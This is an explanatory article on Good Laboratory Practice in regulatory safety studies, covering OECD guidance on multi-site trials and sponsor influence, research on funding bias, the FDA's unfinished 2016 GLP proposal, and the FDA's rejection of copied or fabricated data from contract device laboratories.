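### A wrong spray rate in Greece

The study plan calls for 200 grams of the fungicide's active ingredient per hectare, in 600 liters of water. The Greek plot measures 100 square meters, a hundredth of a hectare, so it should receive 6 liters of spray containing 2 grams. The technician mixes 8 liters at the same strength, to keep the pump and hose full, and expects to have 2 liters left. Only 0.8 liters remain, so the tomatoes have received 7.2 liters, containing 2.4 grams of active ingredient. That is 240 grams per hectare, 20 percent more than planned.

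The technician writes down the volumes, the time of mixing and the time spraying ended. These figures matter more in a residue trial than in a rat study, because the OECD does not expect every station to have its spray mixture analyzed. Collecting and shipping samples from a field is often impractical. The recorded volumes may be the only evidence of how much fungicide the plants received.

The principal investigator examines the sprayer, finds a worn nozzle, and has it replaced and the sprayer recalibrated before the next application. The overdose and the repair go into the raw data. The principal investigator acknowledges the deviation and informs the study director as soon as practicable. The study director must also acknowledge it.

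The principal investigator cannot resolve the problem by changing the planned rate to 240 grams, because that would be an amendment, and amendments are only for intended changes. The study director could, however, amend the plan to add a new plot in Greece if it is still early enough in the season.

The study director next has to judge how the overdose affects the results. Under the OECD's rules for combining residue trials, regulators can treat results as comparable if the application rate is up to 25 percent too high or too low and the other conditions are the same. If the overdose was 20 percent, the study director would probably keep the Greek data and explain why. An overdose of 40 percent is outside the limit, but in 2011 the OECD agreed to consider a method for such cases, the proportionality principle, which assumes that the residue is proportional to the application rate. If the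 Greek tomatoes contained 0.7 milligrams of residue per kilogram after a 40 percent overdose, dividing by 1.4 would give 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for the planned rate. Whether a regulator accepts the adjusted figure is a scientific question outside the scope of GLP.

After the harvest, the principal investigator in Greece signs a field-phase report that describes the overdose and states how far the work complied with GLP. The study director uses it to write the final report. The lead QA compares the two reports and should notice if the final one gives 200 grams per hectare for all eight fields.

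The compliance statement comes last. The overdose alone does not prevent the study director from claiming full compliance for the Greek field, because staff recorded and explained it, as GLP requires for any departure from the plan. If the technician had written down nothing, the study director would lack the information to know whether staff prepared the product correctly. According to the OECD, that is a departure from GLP itself. The compliance statement would have to report it, even if the station had sprayed correctly.

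### The company's own laboratory

The laboratory in Switzerland belongs to the company paying for the trial. GLP allows this, and it is often sensible, because the company's chemists know the molecule and have already developed a method for detecting it. But the OECD requires a sponsor whose site carries out a phase of the study to put that site's operations and the staff involved under the study director's control.

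During the study, a scientist employed by the contractor directs part of the customer's work. The study director and the CRO's management may visit the Swiss laboratory, and the CRO's lead QA may inspect it. The study director must also state in the final report whether the company's work complied with GLP, and cannot leave out a failing to spare the customer embarrassment.

The principal investigator in Switzerland answers to a study director in Germany but works for the sponsor, in the same building as its head of product registration. If the Greek samples show a high residue, the head of registration will want to hear about it at once. In its 2020 paper on sponsors, the OECD said that the sponsor and the principal investigator must avoid communicating directly about the study without including the study director. It also wants a record of what the principal investigator and the study director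 tell each other. An inspector can check those records but would find it much harder to prove that the principal investigator discussed the study with the head of registration over lunch. The rule therefore works best against influence that leaves a trace, such as a changed result or a reanalyzed sample.

The company could instead employ the study director itself and contract out all the experimental work. Its test facility might then be just an office. The OECD expects that office to hold the final reports of all the phases, or all the raw data or authenticated copies. The national monitoring authority can inspect the office for GLP compliance even though nobody does experiments there.

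### Inspections across borders

A regulator in France receives the finished study and has doubts about the Greek field. French inspectors have no authority in Greece, but the OECD's *Requesting and Carrying Out Inspections and Study Audits in Another Country* (Document No. 12, 2000) explains what they can do instead. The 1989 agreement let one country ask another about a laboratory's compliance, but it did not make clear how this applied to test sites. A steering group from eight countries therefore drafted the document in Berlin in September 1999.

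The French monitoring authority writes to its Greek counterpart and justifies the request, because the OECD reserves the procedure for exceptional circumstances. Greek inspectors would normally lead the visit, and French inspectors and the regulator that received the study may attend. France pays for its own people, but Greece cannot charge it for the Greek inspectors' work. The French authority then receives the report in an agreed language, with commercial secrets protected. Where national law allows, a country can make the same kind of request about an independent archive or a firm that supplies QA services.

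If the Greek authority has no time, it can let the French carry out the inspection at their own expense. It can also refuse, but other countries may then reject studies from the station, and the OECD's working group on GLP will be told of the refusal and discuss it. Rejection would harm the station, and therefore the company, although neither made the decision to refuse.

Morocco presents a different problem because it is neither an OECD member nor one of the seven other countries in the system of mutual acceptance. The CRO's management must document why it chose a site outside any national monitoring program. It must also warn the station that inspectors from the country receiving the study may visit if the host country has no monitoring authority.

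Such a visit would be of limited help. The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities* (2019) tells regulators to check the status of every test site in a study, using yearly lists of inspections that the monitoring authorities share. They check whether the site passed, when it was inspected, and whether the inspection covered the right kind of work, in this case residue studies. But an inspection counts for all the countries in the system only if the authority carried it out in its own country. If German inspectors travelled to Morocco and found everything in order, France would still not have to accept their finding.

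The conditions for mutual acceptance apply to every site, so if one of the eight fields fails to meet them, the whole study can lose its guaranteed acceptance, though regulators may still accept it voluntarily. In the final report, the study director has to name any site that did not comply with GLP, so the company can't expect the problem to go unnoticed.

### Several studies instead of one

The company might find it simpler to avoid a multi-site study. It could instead commission eight separate field studies and a ninth for the analysis in Switzerland. Each would have its own director, plan and report, so a weak site in Morocco would compromise only its own study. The OECD discussed this arrangement among the less common ones in section 6.2 of its 2020 paper. Its example is long-term toxicity work split into three studies, one for the animals, one for the analysis of their blood plasma,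 and one for the calculation of how the substance moves through the body.

Nobody inside GLP is then responsible for all the studies together. Each of the nine study directors answers for one study, and there is no lead QA above them. The company is responsible for the integrity of the package, as it would be for any set of reports it submits.

Instead of a common director, the OECD requires clear cross-references to the related studies in each study's plan and report, so that a reader can reconstruct the entire work. The Swiss study has to refer to the field studies that supplied its tomatoes, and the laboratories and stations must record every transfer between them and keep the records. Each study also needs a defined test item and its own conclusion, which the OECD admits can be difficult for a study that consists only of analysis or calculation. The Swiss chemists receive frozen tomatoes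 and report a concentration, and it isn't obvious what they could conclude about the fungicide from that alone.

In a package of separate studies, the director of the Greek study would record, assess and report the overdose, and the director of the Swiss study would correctly report a high residue in sample 7. Both studies would comply with GLP, but neither director would be responsible for deciding whether the overdose explained the high residue. A regulator could work it out from the cross-references, if they were complete and the regulator read both reports with this question in mind.

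A package also makes it easier to leave out results. The plan of a multi-site study names all its sites, and under the OECD Principles the final report should contain all the data that the plan requires. If the Greek results were missing, the gap would be visible in the report itself. In a package, the company decides which reports to send, and the regulator may learn of an omitted study only from a reference in another report.

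According to the OECD, some regulators may not accept a safety study that a sponsor has divided into independently organized studies. The OECD does not give their reasons, but these regulators probably want one scientist, independent of the company's decision to submit, to have looked at all the data and signed for them. A company that prefers separate studies would be wise to ask every regulator concerned before the planting season, since a refusal after the harvest could delay it by another year.

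## How a paying sponsor can influence a study

The company that ordered the solvent study cannot rewrite the study director's conclusion, but it has many chances to influence it before the study director signs. Officials from national GLP programs listed these chances in the OECD's *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020, Document No. 21), which covers unintentional influence as well as deliberate pressure. France and Britain led the drafting group, and the FDA and the EPA took part.

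The OECD wrote the paper for laboratories but hopes sponsors will read it too. Like the 1998 document on sponsors, it is only advice, so even a "must" in it has force only if inspectors treat ignoring it as a breach of the Principles. The wording varies considerably in strength, so the table sorts the main cases by how strongly the OECD objects.

| What the sponsor does | Ruled out | Discouraged | What the laboratory should record |
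|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a test site about its phase | Leaving out the study director | – | Its own communication with the site |
| Supplies study staff | Work outside the laboratory's control | – | Their training, role and employer |
| Supplies QA | – | The arrangement itself, unless unavoidable | The justification, in the study plan |
| Reviews the pathology | – | Review outside GLP without a good reason | The reviewer, the tissues and the correspondence |
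| Comments on the draft report | – | Having no QA audit after the comments | The comments, the drafts or both |
| Delays the report | – | Having no deadline | The deadline, in the plan or contract |
| Stops the study or ends its GLP status | – | – | The reason and the new status |
| Asks to reopen a finished report | New data or reanalysis, with rare exceptions | – | The reason and all the original data |

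### The sponsor's people inside the study

A sponsor's employees sometimes do part of the work because nobody at the laboratory can. If giving an animal the drug requires an unusual operation, for example, the sponsor's surgeon may be the only person who has done it before. The OECD accepts this as long as the surgeon works under the laboratory's control. The laboratory's management approves the surgeon as competent and keeps records of the surgeon's training in GLP and in the laboratory's own procedures. The study plan has to state that the sponsor supplied the surgeon. Any mistakes the surgeon makes are reported to the study director, as they would be for anyone else working on the study.

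The OECD is more worried about a sponsor that supplies the QA staff or picks a contractor to do the QA inspections, because this may create a conflict of interest. It still allows the arrangement if the study plan fully justifies it, for instance because a phase needs a specialist inspector. The laboratory's management then has to formally appoint the outsider and approve their qualifications and independence. It isn't clear how a manager could establish the independence of someone the sponsor pays.

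A sponsor may also audit the laboratory, as any customer might audit a supplier. The audit must stay separate from the laboratory's own systems and must not influence the study's outcome.

The ban on communicating with a test site without the study director's knowledge, which applied to the company's own laboratory in the tomato trial, also covers outside sites that the sponsor has chosen. A site that owes its contract to the sponsor might call the sponsor first when something goes wrong. But the OECD does not stop a sponsor from arguing that a phase is too difficult for GLP laboratories and doing it in its own non-GLP laboratory, even if suitable GLP laboratories exist. Beyond the usual disclosure in the compliance statement, some monitoring authorities require notice and must approve the arrangement.

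When one company owns the laboratory and sells the product, the OECD says the sponsor's representative and the laboratory's management could be the same person. It "strongly recommends", but does not require, that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people.

### The second pathologist

After a rat study, a pathologist judges whether thin slices of tissue look normal under a microscope. Much of this work, called histopathology, is expert opinion, so laboratories commonly ask another pathologist to check some of the slides. GLP does not require this peer review, but most regulators expect it, according to the OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (Document No. 16, 2014).

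The sponsor may choose the reviewer, who may be its own employee. This makes sense because a company pathologist who has seen the substance's effects in several earlier studies knows what to look for and can keep the terminology consistent.

Suppose the low dose in the solvent study was 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the middle dose was 100. The laboratory's pathologist finds swollen liver cells in the middle-dose rats and considers them harmful, so the highest dose without a harmful effect is 25. The company's pathologist then argues that the swelling is a healthy liver's normal response to extra work. If the laboratory's pathologist agrees, the figure becomes 100. Regulators commonly calculate a safe human exposure from this figure, so the new interpretation could quadruple the exposure they allow, even though the slides and measurements are the same.

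The laboratory has to record which tissues the reviewer examined and when. It also has to keep all correspondence about the evaluation between the sponsor, the laboratory and the reviewer, including minutes of teleconferences. In 2017 the OECD clarified that this includes messages about preliminary findings. The reviewer's own notes on individual slides can normally be discarded, but the slides must stay in the archive as long as the raw data. This is probably the best protection, because another pathologist can re-examine the same slides years later.

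If the two pathologists disagree, the laboratory should follow a written, unbiased procedure to resolve the difference. If they still cannot agree, an independent expert or panel may decide, and the final report gives the panel's conclusions.

How much a regulator learns about a resolved disagreement depends on when the review took place. If the reviewer started after the laboratory's pathologist had finished, the final report should discuss any significant change. If the two worked in parallel, the laboratory's pathologist signs the version they agreed on, and the OECD expects only that correspondence about differences that may affect the study's conclusions be kept in the study file. A regulator reading the solvent report would see the name and employer of the company's pathologist, but might not learn that the liver finding had changed unless an inspector opened the file.

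The OECD expects the review to follow GLP, but accepts that the right expert may work at a site that doesn't. The study plan and final report must then justify the choice, and the study director must be satisfied with, among other things, the reviewer's expertise, the security of the slides and the quality assurance of the work. This exception may be becoming more important. A question to British inspectors, published by the quality assurance association RQA, mentions a trend of sponsors leaving GLP monitoring programs for their pathology work. A reviewer employed by such a sponsor would work at a site that GLP inspectors no longer routinely visit.

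### Comments on the draft report

Customers, including AI developers, generally want to read a report before it is final, and they may catch real mistakes. The OECD does not object to this or limit what a sponsor may say. A sponsor could therefore still send a comment like the one Monsanto sent IBT in 1975, though the study director would be free to reject it.

The OECD recommends that the laboratory keep the relevant correspondence, the successive drafts, or both. It strongly recommends that QA audit the report at least once after the study director has dealt with the sponsor's comments. If QA audited only the earlier draft, nobody independent of the study would check the later changes.

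An audit of this kind is good at catching altered numbers but less good at catching softened wording. If the draft reported tumors in seven rats and the final version reported four, QA staff could check both against the pathologist's records. But IBT's "slightly tumorigenic" and Monsanto's "does not appear to be carcinogenic" could both describe tumors in the same seven rats, and choosing between them is a scientific judgment that belongs to the study director.

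### Delaying, stopping and downgrading

A sponsor can also influence a study by not responding. A company that doesn't respond to the draft for a year can keep the study director from signing it and leave an unwelcome study officially unfinished. The same can happen if the company fails to send documents about the test item. In the meantime, the records stay outside the archive, where the OECD considers them at greater risk.

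The OECD strongly advises laboratories to write deadlines into the study plan or the contract. The laboratory could set a maximum time for the sponsor's review, after which the study director issues the final report with or without comments. The OECD does not suggest how long this should be. With a 30-day limit, the solvent company could argue about the liver cells for a month, but the study director would then issue the report even if the company had not replied. A sponsor can refuse to sign such a contract and take its work to a laboratory that will wait longer.

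The sponsor can also stop a study at any time. It may do so for harmless reasons, such as dropping the product, or because it dislikes the results so far. It may already have seen many of them, because the OECD does not object to a laboratory giving the sponsor interim results, provided that they carry no claim of GLP compliance.

If blood tests in week nine suggested liver damage and the company stopped the study, the study director would have to amend the plan to explain why. The laboratory should also keep the company's messages justifying the decision and mark the study as terminated on its master schedule. Some monitoring authorities may expect a summary of the main findings, with a QA audit. If the authority does not ask for one, the blood results could go into the archive without anyone writing a report on them.

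A sponsor can also ask for a GLP study to become a non-GLP study. The work can then continue as ordinary research, and the laboratory again records the reasons and changes the master schedule. The OECD does not list acceptable reasons for either step or ask anyone to inform a regulator. The European Union has tried to close part of this gap with a register of commissioned studies.

A related problem arises when a sponsor asks the laboratory to collect extra blood or tissue samples for its own exploratory research. The study plan must schedule the collection, and the final report should mention it and state that it did not interfere with the study. Some authorities may also require the report to include the exploratory results, because the plan calls for those data. Where the results are not required, the company could learn something about its solvent that the regulator does not.

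### Reopening a finished report

A sponsor that dislikes a final report may ask the laboratory to redo the statistical analysis or add new data. The OECD says that amendments to a final report are for correcting errors and omissions, and that using them to reanalyze data or add new results is inappropriate except in exceptional circumstances.

The main accepted reason for reopening a finished study is a request from the regulator, which might want a different statistical analysis or another look at the tissue slides. Monitoring authorities will usually refuse if the request comes from the sponsor or the laboratory, though most consider each case separately. When a study is reopened, all the original data stay in the report, and the report amendment gives the reason. Any work outside the original study plan also needs an amendment to the plan.

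This rule involves a public authority before the sponsor gets what it wants. But the laboratory and the sponsor can settle draft comments, delays and terminations between themselves, and an inspector may or may not read about them later.

### What a record can do

Most of the OECD's remedies amount to keeping correspondence, so that an inspector can reconstruct each decision and the sponsor's part in it. In the IBT case, historians had to learn of Monsanto's request from internal company papers. Today the laboratory should have a copy of such a request in the study file, and an inspector could ask for it. A manager who knows that will hesitate to send one.

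The manager might also telephone. Document No. 16 calls for minutes of teleconferences about pathology, but the 2020 paper does not mention telephone conversations. Even a complete file is useful only if somebody reads it, and monitoring authorities audit only a sample of studies.

Repeat business is a harder problem because it can influence a laboratory without any message from the customer. The OECD warns that a CRO may be so eager to please its customer that it neglects compliance and data integrity. For example, a pathologist at a laboratory that gets half its income from the solvent company might see a borderline change in a rat's liver, remember the argument over the last study, and call the change minimal. The study file would show no sign of influence, because the company never asked for anything.

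The OECD makes the laboratory's management responsible for keeping studies free from outside influence. Those managers also want the next contract, and they decide who will direct the next study. If they give in to a sponsor, the laboratory could lose its GLP status, and with it the rest of its regulatory customers. That gives a laboratory with fifty customers of similar size a strong reason to risk offending one of them, but the reason is much weaker for a laboratory that depends on one or two. The OECD neither limits that dependence nor asks laboratories to disclose it.

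The OECD acknowledges that sponsor influence "is not sufficiently covered and clarified by the GLP principles and guidance". It clarified what inspectors expect but did not change the Principles. Its list of ways a sponsor can influence a study also omits the study's design. A company can avoid finding harm by ordering a test too insensitive to detect it, without interfering in the study afterwards.

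### Do studies find what their sponsors want?

The best-known count of study results by funding source concerns bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and can linings that mimics the hormone estrogen. In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2005) counted 115 low-dose animal studies published by the end of 2004, of which 94 reported significant effects. More than 90 percent of the government-funded studies reported such effects, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Grist's *Key ingredient in clear plastics called unsafe, except by industry* puts the totals at 11 studies funded by industry and 104 funded by governments or universities.

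Chance cannot plausibly explain a split of 0 out of 11 against 94 out of 104. Differences in method might, because the two groups of scientists were often doing different experiments. Some of the evidence comes from critics of industry, vom Saal and Welshons (2006), who pointed out in *Large effects from small exposures* that many of the studies that found nothing used a strain of rat that barely responds to estrogen, even in the form of potent drugs. Others had no positive control, a group of animals that receives a substance known to cause the effect. Without one, a negative result may mean only that the test could not have detected anything.

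Regulators criticized the academic studies. The review *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* reports that the FDA set aside seven of eight animal studies that had found harm at low doses, for reasons that included unclear methods, fewer than three doses and groups of fewer than ten animals. Journals also tend to prefer positive findings, which would raise the number of academic studies reporting harm. Vom Saal was not neutral, since his own laboratory's mouse experiments had started the controversy.

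Because funding and method vary together, a simple count cannot separate their effects. If a company picks the insensitive rat, its money still affects the result, through the choice of method. But the same rat might also have been chosen out of habit, or because the laboratory has decades of data on it.

In *Credibility of Scientists*, a reply from the environmental group NRDC, Sass (2006) reports that two chemical industry employees, Barrow and Conrad, argued that GLP, peer review, disclosure of funding and the threat of lawsuits keep industry science sound. GLP is weak support for that argument in the case of BPA, because an experiment can comply with GLP even if it uses an unsuitable type of rat.

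Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, argue that industry-funded studies favor the sponsor's product even when their methods are as sound as those of other studies. Some of the authors work for environmental groups. The paper cites, for example, a systematic review of 51 animal studies of the herbicide atrazine, which found no difference in methodological quality between industry-funded studies and the rest. Among the studies that used realistic concentrations, 2 of the 11 funded by industry concluded that atrazine was harmful, compared with 12 of the 24 with other funding.

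That is weaker evidence than the BPA count. With so few studies, a gap this large would appear about 7 times in 100 even if funding made no difference. Quality scores are also based on things like randomization and blinding, and a study can score well on both while using an animal or a dose that makes harm hard to find.

A dispute over the herbicide paraquat shows how hard it is to tell whether two methods are the same. The EPA noted in 2019 that industry-sponsored studies mostly found no loss of the nerve cells involved in Parkinson's disease, while other studies with a similar exposure design did. Scientists at the US National Toxicology Program looked at the same data and concluded that the industry studies were unlikely to show the damage because they were too short and their doses were too far apart.

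The evidence from drug research is also mixed. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found favorable results in 9 of 19 industry-sponsored animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, compared with 18 of 25 others. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the companies were exaggerating their products' benefits. *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship* found that industry-sponsored animal studies of a class of diabetes drugs reported both larger benefits and larger harms. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animal studies, more than it would when testing a herbicide it already sells.

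None of these counts measures the kind of sponsor influence that Document No. 21 covers. They mostly compare published papers, which rarely describe what the sponsor did. Of the 47 statin studies that named a sponsor, 45 did not mention whether it was involved in the work. GLP study files should contain that information, but they are confidential. According to Woodruff and colleagues, the US National Academies said in 2021 that the effect of funding on GLP studies by contract laboratories still needed to be quantified.

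Removing industry funding does not end the disputes either. In 2012 US government agencies launched a joint project with academics, called Clarity, to resolve the dispute over BPA. The government ran the standard regulatory study itself. Environmental Health News' *Exposed* reported disputes about the study's statistics and about whether BPA had contaminated the control animals, along with hints of industry influence on the FDA.

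The European Food Safety Authority had relied on industry-funded GLP studies of BPA, but in its latest review it included academic research and cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues, 2024) welcomed the change, while Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment opposed it. The decision shows how much a safety estimate can depend on which studies a regulator counts, but not that sponsors had distorted the older studies.

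Woodruff and colleagues propose that the regulator hire independent researchers and charge the industry for the work. A laboratory's next contract would then depend on the regulator instead of the company whose chemical it was testing. The laboratory might try to please the regulator, but a regulator usually has less money at stake in the result.

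## How the United States holds sponsors to account

In August 2016 the FDA proposed to require sponsors in the United States to do much of what the OECD only advises. Ten years later the proposal has not become a rule. The FDA has since caught laboratories copying and inventing data for medical device companies. It has responded by refusing to accept the laboratories' work, which places much of the burden on the companies that paid for it.

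### What the FDA proposed

The FDA began in December 2010 by asking for comments on nine subjects, including sponsors' responsibilities and multi-site studies. It received about 90, and says the working group that reviewed them had members from all its centers, the EPA, the Department of Agriculture and the National Institutes of Health.

Many commenters thought the existing regulation, which the FDA had last amended in 1987, was basically adequate for multi-site studies. The FDA had planned only to add some definitions. By 2016 it wanted to go further, because a study could now involve several contracts and subcontracts for different phases. It proposed to redefine "testing facility" so that the rule would fit a study at one laboratory or at many, and to require a single final report.

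The FDA also proposed a new term, "contracted person", for any independent contractor who takes on part of the responsibility for conducting a study, whether or not the sponsor hires them directly. A CRO with a thousand employees would be a contracted person, and so would a veterinary cardiologist paid to examine one group of dogs. The broad term meant the agency did not have to list every kind of contractor. Under the proposal, the FDA could have disqualified any person who conducts a phase of a study, whereas the present rule on disqualification covers testing facilities.

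The proposed rule would have given sponsors their own section of the regulation. American GLP currently requires little of a sponsor beyond telling its contractors that GLP applies and approving the study plan. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association, went through the new duties one by one in a January 2017 letter. The table lists those it wanted to remove or change (BIO, 2017).

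| Proposed duty of the sponsor | What BIO asked for |
|---|---|
| Ensure that the study plan meets the rule's requirements | Delete it |
| Hire only contractors accredited for animal welfare | Also accept individuals with suitable training and experience |
| Document that every contracted person is qualified | Ensure only that somebody documents it |
| Establish communication among everyone conducting the study, and document the sponsor's part in it | Document only what is needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report |
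| Approve and sign every amendment to the plan before it takes effect | Delete it |
| Include study reports in the application | Allow 120 days for the final report |

The FDA argued for relying on sponsors because its own capacity for inspections was limited. A sponsor chooses the laboratory, pays it and can visit it during the study, so the sponsor can notice problems that a government inspector might never have the chance to see.

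The FDA estimated that the whole rule would cost $51.9 million a year, with a range of $34.4 million to $69.3 million. Most of that would go on reading the rule, training, writing and updating procedures, and keeping more records. The cost could be heavy for very small firms. The agency estimated it at between 1.87 and 8.94 percent of average annual sales for dental equipment makers with fewer than ten workers, but did not know how many of these firms ran studies that the rule would cover.

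The FDA had too little information to quantify the benefits. It expected the new duties to produce better and more reliable data, but could not estimate how many bad studies they would prevent or what a bad study costs. Its figures therefore do not show whether the sponsor section was worth the money, or how much of the $51.9 million cost came from that section.

### BIO's objection

BIO mainly objected that the study director would no longer be the single point of control. It argued that the proposal would spread control across several managers, the sponsor, contributing scientists, principal investigators and QA, making it hard to tell who was ultimately accountable if something went wrong. BIO thought that the study director's control and the laboratory management's duties were enough, and that giving sponsors more duties would not improve the quality of studies.

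BIO's members include the companies that would have had to carry out the new duties, so they had an interest in leaving responsibility with the laboratory, but some of the argument is right.

BIO's letter is most convincing on amendments. Under the proposal, the study director could no longer have changed the plan without the sponsor's signature. BIO warned that this could delay scientifically necessary changes and that animals might suffer in the meantime. The requirement was meant to make sponsors more responsible, but it would also have given them more influence over the study by letting them veto changes. A sponsor that did not want to know about liver damage, for example, could have declined to sign an amendment adding a test for it. BIO did not raise this point, perhaps because it represents sponsors.

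The duty to establish communication has a different fault, which is that the proposal gave the study director a similar task. If a test site never heard about a change of dose, the sponsor and the study director could each say that the other should have passed it on. BIO asked the FDA to clarify whether the study director had ultimate responsibility, and a sentence in the final rule could have settled that.

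The objection is much weaker for duties that come before or after the study. A sponsor that checks a contractor's qualifications before signing the contract takes no decision away from the study director, who may not have been appointed yet. A sponsor that includes the full report in its application does not either. BIO's complaints about these duties were mostly about duplicate records and deadlines.

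Keeping a record of communications makes the sponsor's influence easier to see, but it does not transfer control. The OECD advised laboratories in 2020 to keep much of this correspondence, and the FDA's proposal would have made record-keeping a legal duty of the sponsor as well. BIO's narrower wording would have covered only communications "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report", so somebody would have had to decide which ones were necessary. The Monsanto manager who asked IBT to change "slightly tumorigenic" might well have thought that his request did not need to be kept.

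The FDA had anticipated the worry about control. Its proposal kept the study director as "the sole point of study control", except that the director would have had to defer to the attending veterinarian on animal welfare, particularly when animals were in pain. It described the duties of management, the study director and QA as overlapping in places, so that each could check the others. The agency asked for comments on whether the changes would undermine any of these roles.

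The FDA and BIO both wanted one person in charge of the study. They disagreed about whether making others legally responsible for checking that person's work would weaken his or her authority. The EPA already requires the sponsor and the study director to sign the same statement on GLP compliance, which suggests that it doesn't have to. The amendment rule went beyond checking, and the FDA could have dropped it and kept the rest of the sponsor section.

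### Other complaints and the rule's fate

BIO also opposed the central part of the proposal, a "GLP Quality System" that would have required laboratory managers to set up, document and regularly review their whole system for managing quality. The FDA had modeled parts of it on its rules for manufacturing medical devices. BIO objected that such systems are meant to help factories produce consistent goods, while a GLP laboratory produces a report and a collection of data. It added that managers could not impartially review a system they had designed themselves.

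BIO also read the proposal as giving FDA inspectors access to QA's findings, and warned that QA staff would then record less. Pfizer, Novartis and more than 170 other companies also sent criticisms and requests for clarification (Brennan, 2017, *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations*).

The FDA never issued a final version of the 2016 proposal. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, classed the GLP rule as a long-term action in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September. The agenda gave August 2026 as the date for a new proposal, which would also withdraw the 2016 one. The department's summary of the new proposal covers a "modern quality system" and a chance for certain people to be heard before the FDA disqualifies them. It does not mention sponsors, so it is unclear whether the duties that BIO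 objected to will return.

Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* on August 14, 2026, that the department had posted its latest agenda, which included the GLP proposal. The agenda lists only what agencies plan to do. They frequently miss the dates they list, sometimes by several years, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

### Copied results from device laboratories

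Medical device companies rely heavily on outside laboratories. Before a company can sell a new catheter, for example, it needs evidence that the material will not irritate or poison the tissue it touches. The tests that provide this evidence are called biocompatibility tests, and many of them use animals. Many companies do not have the facilities or specialists to do them themselves.

In February 2024, FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) warned device companies that an increasing number of contract laboratories were producing data they had fabricated or copied from submissions for other devices. Many of these laboratories were in China and India. The letter did not name any of them.

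That September, the FDA publicly named two laboratories when it sent warning letters to Mid-Link in Tianjin and the Sanitation & Environment Technology Institute of Soochow University in Suzhou. Its inspectors had visited both earlier in the year. According to the FDA, they found "pervasive failures" in data management, quality assurance, staff training and oversight. Staff had not accurately recorded and verified key data, and both laboratories had failed to identify their test animals adequately. Without reliable identification, nobody can be sure which animal a result belongs to. Lenz (2025) noted in *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* that the letters cited violations of the GLP regulation.

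The FDA's next finding was more serious than bad record-keeping. The agency said in its *Notification of Data Integrity* that its analysis of data showed the Soochow institute had, in several instances, copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. It reached the same conclusion about Mid-Link. In letters to the two laboratories, the FDA called some results "highly improbable" and concluded that neither had adequately dealt with its earlier concerns, according to *FDA Accuses Third Party Testing Labs of Falsifying Data*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

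The FDA announced that it would reject all data from all studies conducted at the two laboratories until they fixed the problems. Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) dates the announcement to May 22, 2025. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* now also lists a third Chinese laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, with the same finding and penalty. The problem may also extend beyond devices. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in June 2026 that the agency had warned about outside laboratories falsifying drug data.

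### What it meant for the companies that bought the data

Suppose a small company with a new catheter had placed its biocompatibility tests with one of the first two laboratories in March 2024. It might have read the FDA's letter from the month before, but it would have found no warning there about this laboratory in particular. By September the test report might have been in a submission under FDA review. The agency then said it did not intend to authorize devices if the decision depended on data from either laboratory.

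From May 2025 the FDA was rejecting every study from the laboratory, not only those it had identified as copied, so the company's own study would have been rejected even if it was genuine. This is harsh on a customer that received honest work, but a reviewer has little reason to trust the other studies from a laboratory that has several times submitted results copied from another study.

The company could then have paid another laboratory to repeat the tests, which would have taken more months and more animals, or waited for the first laboratory to satisfy the FDA. According to Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025), the laboratories themselves had to provide sufficient evidence that they had solved their problems, so a customer could do little to speed up the process.

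The FDA said in its 2024 letter that unreliable data from a laboratory call into question the integrity of the entire file. A reviewer who found a copied animal study might therefore also look harder at the company's other evidence, such as the strength tests it did in its own workshop.

In September 2024 the FDA said that some affected devices might already be on the market, and that it was evaluating past submissions and would act on any risk to public health. In its public announcements, the agency named the laboratories but not their customers, and did not say how many devices had failed to get authorization because of the bad data, so the total cost to sponsors is unknown. It acknowledged that patients might get new devices later or not at all.

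The FDA didn't need the sponsor section of 2016 to do any of this. It held that a company may use an outside laboratory but remains responsible for the accuracy of the data it submits. By refusing the data, the FDA can enforce that responsibility without proving that the company was careless. This also gives sponsors a reason to worry about results that look good, because a company now risks losing all of its laboratory's clean reports if the FDA finds copying elsewhere in the laboratory's work.

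### What the FDA told sponsors to check

In its 2024 letter, the FDA mainly asked device companies to assess a laboratory properly before relying on it and to examine closely all data they had not produced themselves, especially data from biocompatibility tests. The FDA runs a voluntary accreditation scheme for testing laboratories and encourages companies to use accredited ones, but it warned that accreditation does not replace a company's own assessment of the data.

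The agency accepted that a company may struggle to recognize results copied from someone else's submission. But it expected companies to notice results that were improbable or impossible on their face, or that did not fit what they already knew about the device. The catheter company should ask questions if a report showed twenty guinea pigs gaining exactly the same weight every week, or if the laboratory found no irritation in any animal when the company's chemists knew that the coating released a mild irritant.

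Lenz and Mullen (2024), in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*, a post on an FDA law blog, complained that the letter gave companies little new information. The letter mentioned fraud in its title but did not explain what the laboratories had done. An explanation might have helped companies recognize a bad laboratory. Lenz and Mullen also pointed out that device firms of any size find it hard to maintain the expertise for such testing. A company that hires a laboratory because it has no toxicologist may have no one who can spot an improbable toxicology result.

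The criticism was fair in March 2024. The FDA has since answered part of it by naming three laboratories and publishing its letters to them. It may have had a reason to say little about how it detects copied data, since the details would also help people avoid detection.

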